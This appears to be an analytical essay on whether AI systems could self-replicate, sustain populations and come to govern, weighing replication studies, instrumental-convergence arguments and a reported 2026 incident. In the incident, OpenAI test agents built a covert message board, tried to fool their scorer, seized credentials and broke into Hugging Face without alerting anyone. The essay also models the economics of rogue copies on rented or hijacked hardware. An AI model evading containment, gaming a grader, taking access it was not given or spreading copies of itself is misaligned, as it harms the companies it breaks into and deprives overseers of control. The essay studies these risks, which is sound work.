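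Outside experts disagree less than the headlines might suggest, and none of those quoted here says that self-replicating AI can't happen. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Bailey expects self-replicating models too, but leaves open what form they will take and how much harm they will do. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the research technically interesting but, Mediafax reports, suspected some exaggeration by the company and thought that running a model on cheap televisions was no great threat in itself. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University sees the scenario as a possibility worth studying, though she thinks nobody knows how likely it is.

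### Why a 2026 review still says "speculative"

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews the evidence on eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. It rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", lower than the evidence for deception or self-preservation. This rating looks strange given the results above.

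The rating rests on two studies, the Fudan paper of March 2025 and RepliBench. Three of the reviewers scored each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it and whether the results would carry over to the real world. Both studies got a mark of reasonable on the first question and caution on the other two. The reviewers then judged that the Fudan paper made replication "weakly plausible" and that RepliBench made it "weakly implausible". Under their rules, that combination gives a rating of "speculative".

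The two studies disagree much less than this suggests. Pan and colleagues tested whether an agent could make a running copy of itself on a machine it could already use, and found that 11 models could. AISI tested whether an agent could also obtain its weights, cover its costs and stay hidden, and found that none could. Both results can be correct for the same model. Uuk and colleagues come close to saying so when they call the studies complementary, and they define autonomous replication to include maintaining copies as well as making them. Pan and colleagues' study is more relevant to premise 1, which concerns only making copies. AISI's RepliBench bears mainly on premise 3, whether copies could sustain themselves.

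The review is also out of date on this point, as it acknowledges. Its search covered studies up to August 2025, and it covers systems only to the middle of that year. It includes nothing on Palisade's study, the Toronto preprint or Anthropic's television boxes. If raters gave the Palisade and Toronto studies the same marks as Fudan's, the rating under the review's rules would probably be "weakly plausible". A higher rating would require a study with better marks for coverage or realism.

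Tests of self-replication may never be fully realistic because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities would be irresponsible. Nobody should release a self-replicating agent on the internet to see how far it gets, so sceptics who will accept nothing less are demanding evidence that only a disaster could provide. But researchers can fix some weaknesses of the existing tests without endangering anyone, by adding firewalls, monitoring and human defenders to a closed network and by making the agent search for suitable machines among unsuitable ones. Until they do, the high success rates apply only to undefended machines.

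### What the tests have and haven't shown

In both the Fudan and the Palisade tests, agents copied their own files and started running the copies. In Palisade's tests, copies also made further copies, at low rates. All of these agents ran on open-weight models. Whether the strongest closed models could do the same depends on whether they could get access to their own weights. Claude Opus 4.6 installs a large model well enough, but no test has had it take its own weights from Anthropic's servers, and AISI's simulated version of that theft was among the hardest tasks for models in 2025.

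No population of copies has paid for its own hardware. The researchers paid for the servers in every test. RepliBench includes tasks that test some of the skills copies would need to pay their own way. Models did well at handling cryptocurrency and had some success at persuading simulated people to hand over money.

The remaining case is a system that designs a successor different from itself. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) demonstrates this on a small scale. Its replicator is a tiny language model trained to produce a single text, a program that builds and trains a new model to produce the same text. This is almost exactly von Neumann's scheme, with the text as the description. Each model in the line produced 20 texts, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies in three successive generations. The rest contained errors, all of them fatal. When Hintze added passages to the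 text that had no effect on the program, errors in those passages survived and later generations inherited them.

Hintze then asked larger models to write such a program from scratch. Five of nine leading models produced a working one whose offspring also reproduced. So did two of seven mid-sized open-weight models, but none of the 18 smaller ones he ran on local machines. Some large AI models can therefore design a new replicator on request, but these replicators have about a million parameters and can only reproduce.

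Passing on real abilities this way is much harder. Hintze trained a new model on the output of an existing one with 0.6 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The new model learned the program almost perfectly but acquired only part of its parent's knowledge, and the process took billions of tokens and days of computing. He concludes that large models can't reproduce this way for now, for both technical and economic reasons. They would have to copy their weights instead, which is exact and takes little computing. But exact copies don't vary, so selection would have no differences to act on.

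## Why a system might spread or seek power unasked

In the replication tests, researchers told the agents to copy themselves, so the results don't show whether a system would spread, or seek power in some other way, without being told to. Premise 2 also covers systems that act on orders. That case is much easier to accept because people already release harmful software on purpose. The harder question is why a system would spread or seek power unasked.

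Researchers have offered three explanations. Power might be useful for whatever task a system has, selection might favour systems that spread, or training might reward success however a system achieves it. All three could be true at once, and an attack by OpenAI's agents on another AI firm in July 2026 provides some evidence on each.

### Power as a means to other ends

The best-known explanation comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

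1. An AI agent has a final goal, which could be almost anything, such as proving theorems or selling shoes.
2. Whatever the goal, the agent is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, becomes more capable and acquires more resources.
3. A capable agent will choose means that make success more likely.
4. Capable agents with very different goals will therefore tend to seek the same few things.

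An instrumental goal is one an agent seeks because it helps with almost any other aim. Copying itself is an obvious candidate, because a copy can carry on if somebody shuts down the original, and two copies can usually do more than one. An agent that sells shoes has a reason to stay switched on even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't sell any while it is off. Bostrom concluded, with some hedging, that building machines far more intelligent than people could by default end in catastrophe.

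J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), tested the argument with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. He imagined an agent called Sia whose desires nobody knows. Each way the world might turn out, W, has a number D(W) that measures how well it satisfies her, and Gallow treated these numbers as random. Each act A gives every world a probability P_A(W). Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities:

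EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × D(W)

With only two acts to choose from, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. This holds even if the acts are "copy yourself to another server" and "stay where you are". For every set of desires that favours copying, there is an equally likely mirror image that favours staying put. (Gallow assumes here that the numbers are independent of each other and symmetrical around a common average.)

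With three or more acts, Sia is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. The expected utility of an act with many possible outcomes is an average of many random numbers, so it stays near the middle and is seldom the highest. Suppose one act is certain to lead to one world, two others each lead to one of four equally likely worlds, and no world can follow from more than one act. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, Sia will choose the first act about 40 percent of the time, rather than the 33 percent expected without bias, which is a real effect but far weaker than a drive to take over the world.

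Gallow found two more biases, one towards keeping present desires and the other towards choices that leave more options open later. He found no bias towards self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases support Bostrom's conclusion weakly at best. Southan, Ward and Semler go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

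The weak point in Gallow's result is its assumption that desires are random. If the values Sia assigns to different outcomes are independent, knowing how much she values a world with a million proved theorems doesn't help predict how much she values a world with a million and one. Real agents have recognisable tasks, and for a great many tasks, extra money and computing time help in most of the ways things could turn out. Gallow shows that we can't predict that an agent will seek resources when we know nothing about its goals, but he doesn't show what agents will do with the goals developers actually give them. Even a preference for keeping options open is close to what many people mean by seeking power.

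In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original argument. He concludes that the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth" but may not predict much, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That is worrying for distant scenarios, but it gives little guidance on present agents, which have no such chance.

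*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that an agent will not necessarily do something just because it would help the agent achieve its goals. Most people could achieve more of their goals with a stolen million pounds, but few try to steal it, because they also have goals that theft would damage. An AI agent with several goals might likewise not seek power. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that agents care so little about the consequences that they would accept disempowering humanity to achieve their goals. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that nation-states seek power without destroying every competitor.

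These objections are good against predictions of a takeover but weaker against premise 2. An agent can copy itself to a second server without aiming to harm anyone. It only has to prioritize finishing its task over staying where its owners put it.

There is also a little direct evidence of agents trying to acquire resources unasked. In December 2025, according to the Hindustan Times, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model noted that agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation. Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted this, but the attempts alone don't show whether the agents wanted money for their tasks or were repeating something they had learned in training.

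### Selection

Selection does not depend on what any system wants. It requires three conditions:

- Variation: the systems differ from each other.
- Inheritance: copies or successors resemble the systems they came from.
- Unequal reproduction: some of the differences affect how many copies a system leaves.

When all three conditions hold, a small advantage compounds. If one system in a hundred belongs to a variant that leaves 10 percent more copies per round than the others, that variant will make up more than half of the population after 49 rounds.

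Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection. Developers produce many different systems, base new ones on what worked in the old ones, and make more use of the most successful. No system has to copy itself, because people do the copying. Hendrycks expects competition between firms, and between armed forces, to favour systems that act on their own and gain influence, whether or not this is good for people. He calls such systems selfish in roughly the sense that biologists call genes selfish, which describes what helps them spread and implies nothing about their motives.

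But people who decide which variants reproduce can also choose the tame ones, as dog breeders do. Hendrycks's case therefore depends on competition leaving developers little choice. A firm can withdraw a profitable model that misbehaves, but it loses money if its rivals keep theirs. How much it loses depends on customers and regulators as well as rivals, so the pressure to keep such a model could vary from market to market.

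Exact copies of a runaway system do not vary, so selection can act on them only if something, such as further training, alters their weights, or if they inherit different instructions or notes. Inherited notes can make a difference, as they did in Anthropic's test on unfamiliar hardware, but selection also requires that they affect how many copies each system leaves. A note on where to find poorly guarded servers would do that, but presumably not one on how to format spreadsheets.

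Selection among unauthorised copies needs a population that lasts for many rounds of copying, so it can't explain why the first copy would escape. But it could make a later population much harder to remove than the first copies. Selection by developers can shape a system before it has ever copied itself.

### Training that rewards success by any means

Developers train agents partly by setting them tasks, scoring the results and adjusting the weights so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely. If an agent cheats and the scorer doesn't notice, training makes cheating more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking.

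In its August 2026 technical report on the July attack, OpenAI describes some examples. One agent had to recreate software that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the original and handed in a copy. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a site that gave it no way to set one. The agent took full control of the machine and changed the time. Both agents received a reward. When OpenAI later reviewed the agents' written reasoning, it found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had become more common during training.

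In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio compares such systems to corporations. Society wants useful goods and services from a corporation but tells it to maximise profit within the law, and the corporation finds the loopholes. Bengio also describes a worse case, in which a system gains control of its own reward and will then do anything to keep receiving it. OpenAI's examples are much less extreme, since those agents cheated only to complete their assigned tasks.

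An agent trained in this way could spread or seek power out of a habit of treating barriers as problems to solve, even without a lasting desire for power. Developers have good commercial reasons to encourage a very similar habit, because customers want an agent that finds a way round a broken tool. OpenAI admits that the line between acceptable and unacceptable workarounds is hard to draw in training, since finding a shortcut is often what an intelligent agent should do.

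### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities, and relied on a closed environment to contain them. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and bring back a secret code as proof. Many of these tasks were probably impossible, since 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests.

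Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways around them. On 8 July, some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in an internal store of software packages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both of which study the risks of AI, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they gained control of parts of the company's systems and took private data and code.

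About 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

#### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July an alert about its own systems led OpenAI to investigate, and its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

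OpenAI could have found out much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. In May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents taking the same test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' traffic brought down the package store. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

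#### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions to the tasks, but Wijk and colleagues found that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and they inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained each code. OpenAI was not using such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

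The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. These counts are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the transcripts and the investigators had no time to check its classifications carefully. Some of the attackers had run on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

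Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One described the attack as "outside intended scope", then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation. No agent alerted a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered doing so.

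#### Evidence for the three explanations

The attack supports part of Omohundro and Bostrom's argument. Of the same 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in acquiring credentials or shared infrastructure, although nobody had asked them to. But they showed surprisingly little concern for self-preservation. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances or end their runs, because the results would help the others. One that thought it had already spoiled its chances reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is consistent with the theory, in which survival is only a means to other goals. It suggests that a capable agent won't necessarily resist being stopped, at least when it has little left to gain.

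OpenAI found that its training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, and thinks this probably made them more likely to think of a message board. It deleted the messages from an earlier board on 6 July, but agents had built a new one by 8 July. The research model had been in training while the earlier board was in use, so it kept the habit of communicating this way after the messages were gone.

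Some selection also acted on the agents' conventions, though not on the agents themselves. On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody ever used it. Another had the same idea the next day and asked its peers to reply there. Others copied the practice, and the investigators counted more than 19,000 messages that used mailboxes. The practice varied and spread by imitation, and some forms did better than others, while the weights stayed the same.

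Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe any agent copying itself during the attack. OpenAI's researchers had started the agents, and the program the agents installed on Hugging Face's servers was not a copy of the model but a tool that carried out commands from outside. The attack is good evidence that agents will seek access nobody gave them, but it doesn't show that they would replicate unasked. A copy would have been of little use to them, since they already had hundreds of collaborators.

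### "Rogue" agents or badly contained tools

Journalists and researchers have argued about whether such agents have "gone rogue". Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could cause catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't meet that definition, but most people use "rogue" more loosely, for a system that is no longer under its owners' control.

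Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, takes this second view of the attack, though he doesn't use the word in the remarks the Hindustan Times quotes. "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," he said. He pointed out that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, and warned that similar events could easily occur in financial markets.

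In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody counts "rogue" among "unhelpful anthropomorphisms that are great for clickbait headlines". He thinks the word obscures more important issues, but he takes the incidents seriously. Willison calls the attack "accidental". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI described the agents' actions as "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations".

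The evidence for bad containment is strong. OpenAI turned off safeguards, gave many agents the same login and restarted the tests after agents had broken into the package store. It also reports that its models' tendency to attack outside systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions that customers get. These results are preliminary and come from the company responsible, but they suggest that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting.

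Containment is only part of the explanation. The agents were told to use one particular flaw, understood that they were doing something else and carried on. A better barrier would have stopped the attack without changing what they were trying to do. OpenAI concluded that alignment, the matching of a system's aims to its makers' intentions, had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report on its findings. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also warn that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

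Moody's objection to the word "rogue" is fair if it suggests rebellion, because all the agents' scheming was aimed at passing a test that people had given them. But premise 2 doesn't require rebellion. An agent that breaks into a company to pass a test has still sought power unasked, and it does the company the same harm whether or not it is hostile.

Techdirt also describes an agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to persuade the project's maintainers, the kind of manipulation that an agent in the Hugging Face attack had vetoed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group that tracks reported loss-of-control incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. Such counts also rise when more people use agents or look for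 incidents, so they are a poor measure of how agents' behaviour is changing.

Ten days before the attack, a United Nations panel had given a similar warning. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and growing evidence that some already do. The panel also reported that AI systems in laboratory tests had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The United Nations (2026) describes the panel as 40 independent experts from every region, and Bengio is one of its two chairs.

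The lack of a guarantee is a weak finding, since there is none for human employees either. The documented violations are stronger evidence. They make it unreasonable to assume that forbidding an agent to copy itself will keep it from trying, but they don't show how often it would try.

### When a person gives the order

A system needs none of these reasons to spread if somebody tells it to. Bengio considers this the simplest route to a rogue AI. He argues that once a recipe for building one is generally available, one or a few people who want to cause mass harm could do it. At present such people are rare and mostly lack the means. Cheaper hardware and better open-weight models would give more of them the means, and a developer could not stop them by training its own models carefully.

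A more ordinary danger is deliberate use by criminals. OpenAI expects attackers to adopt groups of agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, and it calls this a credible near-term threat. The agents would not need an unusual motive, since a researcher's instruction was enough in Palisade's tests.

This makes premise 2 as a whole much more likely than the part about systems acting unasked. But a person who has copies made usually wants something from them, such as money or stolen data, and so has a reason to keep them under control. The later premises may therefore be harder to satisfy this way, unless the owner wants destruction for its own sake or loses control by mistake.

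Orders can also be vague. If someone tells an agent to make as much money as possible, it might rent servers and fill them with copies of itself, even though nobody asked for the copies. Similarly, OpenAI's agents had orders to pass a test and broke into Hugging Face without being told to.

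## Could a population of copies keep itself going and grow?

A population of copies grows only if new copies appear faster than old ones stop. Premise 3 therefore depends on what a copy costs to run, who pays for it, and how soon somebody finds and removes it, as much as on the copies' skill.

### A simple model of growth

Let N be the number of running copies. Each month every copy makes b new ones on average, and a share d of the copies stops, because somebody removes them or the money runs out. Then

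N(next month) = N(now) × (1 + b − d)

Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that 100 copies escape and that b is 0.5, so each makes half a copy a month. If d is 0.3, meaning 30 percent of copies are lost each month, the population grows by 20 percent a month and reaches about 7,950 after 24 months. If d is 0.6, it shrinks by 10 percent a month and about 8 copies remain after the same period. The copies are equally good at copying in both cases, but the population grows only if b exceeds d. We can learn little about whether it does from the escape of a first copy.

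A copy lasts 1/d months on average and makes b/d copies in that time, which is 1.67 in the growing population and 0.83 in the shrinking one. A population grows if this number is above one. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for a disease, which spreads if each patient infects more than one other person on average.

A small population can die out by chance even if copies appear faster than they stop. In the standard version of the model, each copy makes new copies at an average rate b and stops at an average rate d, both at random moments. When b is larger than d, a population that starts from a single copy dies out with probability d/b. If b is 0.5 and d is 0.3, that probability is 60 percent. Several escapes could therefore fail before one took hold, and the early failures wouldn't show that defenders had solved the problem.

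A population that would otherwise shrink can also persist if people keep adding copies to it. With b at 0.5 and d at 0.6, releasing 100 new copies every month would hold the population at about 1,000.

In reality neither rate stays constant. Copies use up the easy targets first, which lowers b, and d can jump when defenders discover a weakness that all the copies share.

### Earning the rent

A copy on rented hardware has to cover its rent. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B, which copied itself in some of Palisade's tests, take up about 119 gigabytes, according to Live Science. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs two. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the price of an H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026. The table applies that price to three models over a 30-day month, counting only the memory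 the weights occupy.

| Model | H100s needed | Rent per month | Result in replication tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | about $2,100 | Copied itself in 33% of runs |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 2 | about $4,250 | Copied itself in 19% of runs |
| GLM-5.2 | at least 13 | $27,600 or more | Spread a smaller model in a simplified network |

Suppose a copy pays rent R, earns Y a month and spends everything left over on the first month's rent for new copies. Then

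b = (Y − R) / R

A copy of Qwen3.5-122B would have to earn about $6,400 a month for b to reach 0.5, and about $5,500 a month just to replace losses of 30 percent.

The real rent could be higher or lower. One set of chips can handle many requests at once, so a copy could do several jobs in parallel for the same money. But an agent would be an anonymous customer that can't show a company registration or a credit history, so it would probably pay the advertised price or more. In mid-October, the median advertised price was $3.53 an hour, while actual transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

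Income is much harder to estimate. A copy of an open-weight model has nothing exclusive to sell, because anyone can rent the same chips and offer the same work. Competition should push the price of that work towards the cost of running the model, leaving little money for reproduction. Fraud might pay better, but its victims complain, so it raises d as well as b.

Copies would find it even harder to support themselves through honest work in 2026, because token prices have fallen while chip rents have risen. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that token prices had fallen nearly 60 percent since May. She also said that customers renewing long rentals of older chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, as Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports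 that rents have risen since January by 35 percent for the H100 and 160 percent for its successor, the H200.

A copy that sold text by the token would therefore be earning less per token and paying more for its chips. But rents have risen because customers find the chips worth the price, so some of them are clearly earning more from the chips than they pay in rent. The copies would have to do as well as those customers without having a bank account or a reputation.

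### Making somebody else pay

Copies that steal computing time don't have to earn money to pay for it. In the closest reported case, researchers at the security firm Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, it captured the full instructions of an agent that was designed to attack other systems and allowed to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), the agent did its reasoning on AI models it had hijacked, so the victims paid to run them. Its tasks included stealing passwords and installing software that mines cryptocurrency.

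Symantec thought the agent was designed to sustain itself, "with each compromise capable of funding the next", according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. That matches premise 3 on a small scale, but the design alone doesn't show that the agent succeeded. The decoy never ran the attacker's tools, and Symantec didn't say how many victims the agent had, if any. The firm's count of 127,000 requests covers everything that reached the decoy, so it doesn't measure how far this agent spread.

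The agent also did not copy a model. People wrote and launched it, and it used whatever models it could find, so it would have lost one each time an owner closed off access. The prototype virus that Clark describes carries its own model, so it does not depend on finding others.

Powerful chips are hard to steal unnoticed, though, because somebody is usually using them. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that the computing power Nvidia has supplied to large and specialist cloud companies is running at full load, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*, a Chinese news report. A hijacked chip in one of those companies' data centres would already be working for a paying customer, who would notice the slowdown. Universities and smaller firms may leave chips idle for longer and watch them less closely.

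### Small models and capable ones

Cheap household devices, by contrast, get little attention from their owners but can barely run a model. After Anthropic's test on television boxes, Zhou and Freeman estimated what could run on a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that had more than two million devices at its peak. The fleet could hold about 133,000 copies of a model with 26 billion parameters, each split across 15 devices, but its total computing power would be roughly that of 40 H100s (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*). At the November price, anyone could rent that much computing power for about $85,000 a month.

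The number of copies is a poor guide to what a population can do. Together, 133,000 rogue AIs could have less computing power than many university departments can rent.

The copies would also reproduce slowly. Anthropic estimates that a model of this size, running on such boxes, would need 71 to 150 hours to set itself up on new hardware. Tom's Hardware takes the fastest time for a smaller model, 28 hours, and calculates that infecting two million devices would take one agent about 6,300 years. The fleet could grow in far less time because every finished copy would share the work. Growing from one copy to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings. If each copy could make another in 71 hours, those doublings would take seven weeks. If it had to spend 71 hours on each of the new copy's 15 boxes, they would take about two years. Both figures assume that no attempt fails and that nobody disconnects any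 of the boxes.

People do unplug televisions, and splitting a model makes this much worse for the copies. Suppose that 5 percent of the boxes go offline each month and that a copy stops when it loses any one of its 15. The share of copies lost each month is then

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54

A copy could protect itself by keeping spare boxes, at the price of needing even more of them.

A capable model on powerful chips has none of these troubles, but its size makes it hard to copy. Sending hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that a model as powerful as Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest, can't currently feasibly replicate itself because it needs so many resources.

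The trade-off eases as models improve. In Palisade's tests, the newer 27-billion-parameter model copied itself more often than the older one with 122 billion, and it needs half the hardware. Attackers can also avoid part of the trade-off. Tom's Hardware points out that ordinary code could do the routine spreading and consult a model only when something unexpected happened, so most of the captured machines wouldn't need to hold a model.

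*Personality self-replicators* considers agents that copy their persona rather than their weights. The persona is the set of instructions and notes that make an agent behave as it does. These files are tiny and take almost no resources to copy, so b could be very high. But because the copies don't have their own weights, they depend on whoever runs the model they use.

### The forecast of 100,000 rogue copies

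The scenario in *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) gives numbers that can be compared with events. Ånestrand imagined that a sufficiently capable open-weight model would appear in mid-2026 and that people would release copies of it, often with some cryptocurrency to start them off. By November 2026, about 100,000 copies would be running. He expected 70 percent of them to focus on earning money, 20 percent to fight cyberwars for states, 7 percent to pursue other aims and 3 percent to set out to do damage. By April 2027, there would be about a million copies.

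Ånestrand counted a copy as rogue if it replicated itself beyond anyone's control, even if it still sent its earnings to the person who launched it. So most of the copies he counted as rogue are more like businesses that have escaped their owners' control than AIs that have turned against people.

The scenario requires very fast growth and a lot of money. If 1,000 copies had started in June, the population would have had to multiply by about 2.5 every month to reach 100,000 in November, so b would have had to exceed d by 1.5. Renting one H100 for each of the 100,000 copies would cost about $212 million a month. Copies could share chips to lower the bill, but each would then have less computing time to earn money.

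No such population was known by late November 2026. The agent that Symantec caught resembles Ånestrand's largest group in that people built it to make money, but it wasn't a self-replicating model, and nobody has shown that it earned enough to cover its costs. The scenario was more accurate about the technology, since open-weight models that can copy themselves existed by May 2026, at least if copying to Palisade's easy targets counts.

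A population of 100,000 copies of the kind Ånestrand described would have been visible by now, although an individual copy that rented a server and wrote software for clients might look like any other customer. In the scenario, governments form teams to hunt the copies within the first few months, and the public goes through a brief panic.

The most likely reason for its absence is that he set b too high. Installing a copy on an undefended server is much easier than paying for one. We can infer much less about d from the absence, because defenders have not yet had to remove a population like this.

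### Will defenders keep up?

Defenders can use the same AI models as the copies, on far more hardware, and they are allowed to inspect their own networks. Copies of one model also tend to behave alike and share weaknesses, so examining a captured copy could help defenders find the rest. In July, Hugging Face shut out hundreds of OpenAI's agents within days. That is encouraging, but the agents were looking for information about a test and had little reason to try to keep permanent access.

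The shortage of chips also makes it harder for copies to rent computing power. A cloud company with customers waiting loses little by cancelling a suspicious account or questioning who is paying for it. Every model that AISI tested in 2025 failed to get past identity checks.

But this advantage depends on the market. In Ånestrand's scenario, a cloud provider realises that one of its big customers is probably an AI system, and somebody there decides to profit from it instead of reporting it. If the boom ended, more providers would face that temptation. Asianet Newsable reports that investors already doubt whether data-centre operators with heavy debts will earn enough. An operator with idle chips and loans to repay would have a reason not to look closely at a customer who paid on time. Lower rents would then raise b, while less scrutiny from providers would reduce d.

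Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is much more worried about hijacked devices. In September he suggested that AI could take over "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet" within a year or sooner, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). His company's experiments have shown nothing close to that. The more modest claim is that such a botnet would be hard to remove because it would have no central off switch. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, agrees that a system spread over many devices without a central service might be difficult to contain.

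Better AI for defenders doesn't fully solve this problem, because it helps only where somebody uses it. A bank can have an AI agent watch its servers all night, but nobody does that for a $55 television box. Kimwolf's two million devices show how many such machines can be taken over without their owners doing much about it. A population could also become harder to remove if its members ran on different models or inherited different notes, so that a method for finding one no longer found the others.

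At present, d probably exceeds b for capable copies on powerful chips, because the chips are expensive and people monitor most of them. On neglected household devices d could be very low, and the main protection is that models small enough to run there can't yet spread without help. Anthropic expects that protection to weaken within months. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also expects the first such systems to replicate slowly, and wants people to secure vulnerable devices before those systems appear. But a company selling television boxes at $55 has little reason to keep paying for security updates after the sale.

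## What it would mean for AI systems to govern

A population of AI copies that could cover its own costs and survive attempts to remove it would not govern unless it also gained control over institutions, as premise 4 requires. People use the word "govern" so loosely that they could defend almost any answer to whether AI governs. One person might say that AI already governs a country whose prime minister has named a chatbot as a minister, while another might deny that AI governs as long as humans sign the official documents, even if they no longer read them.

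### Office, decisions, options and the last word

Saying that an AI system governs could mean that it holds an office, makes an institution's decisions, sets the options from which others choose, or cannot be overruled. People often meet some of these descriptions but not others. The British king holds the country's highest office but decides very little. A civil servant who draws up a shortlist of contractors can largely decide who gets a contract, even though somebody else signs it. A trial judge makes decisions that a higher court can reverse.

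Holding an office is the easiest of these to check but the least informative. The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in "The Concept of Power" (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Suppose officials follow a program's advice in 980 of 1,000 cases. The program might still have no power over them in this sense, because they might have made the same decisions without it. One could test this by having the officials write down their own views before they see the advice. If they disagreed with the program in 100 cases and followed its advice in 80 of those, it would have a good deal of power over them.

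Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that power also works by keeping questions off the agenda and by shaping what people want, so that no disagreement arises. If an AI system selects the three policies a minister sees, she can still choose freely among them, and Dahl's comparison may miss the system's influence. The philosopher Philip Pettit held in *Republicanism* (1997) that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, whether or not it does, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated.

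### The overruling test

An AI system governs an institution, over some range of decisions, if its outputs settle those decisions (or the options behind them) and the people responsible for the institution can't in practice reverse them. Whether this is true of a given system depends on the answers to three questions:

- Who could overrule the system?
- What would it cost them?
- Would they know that they needed to?

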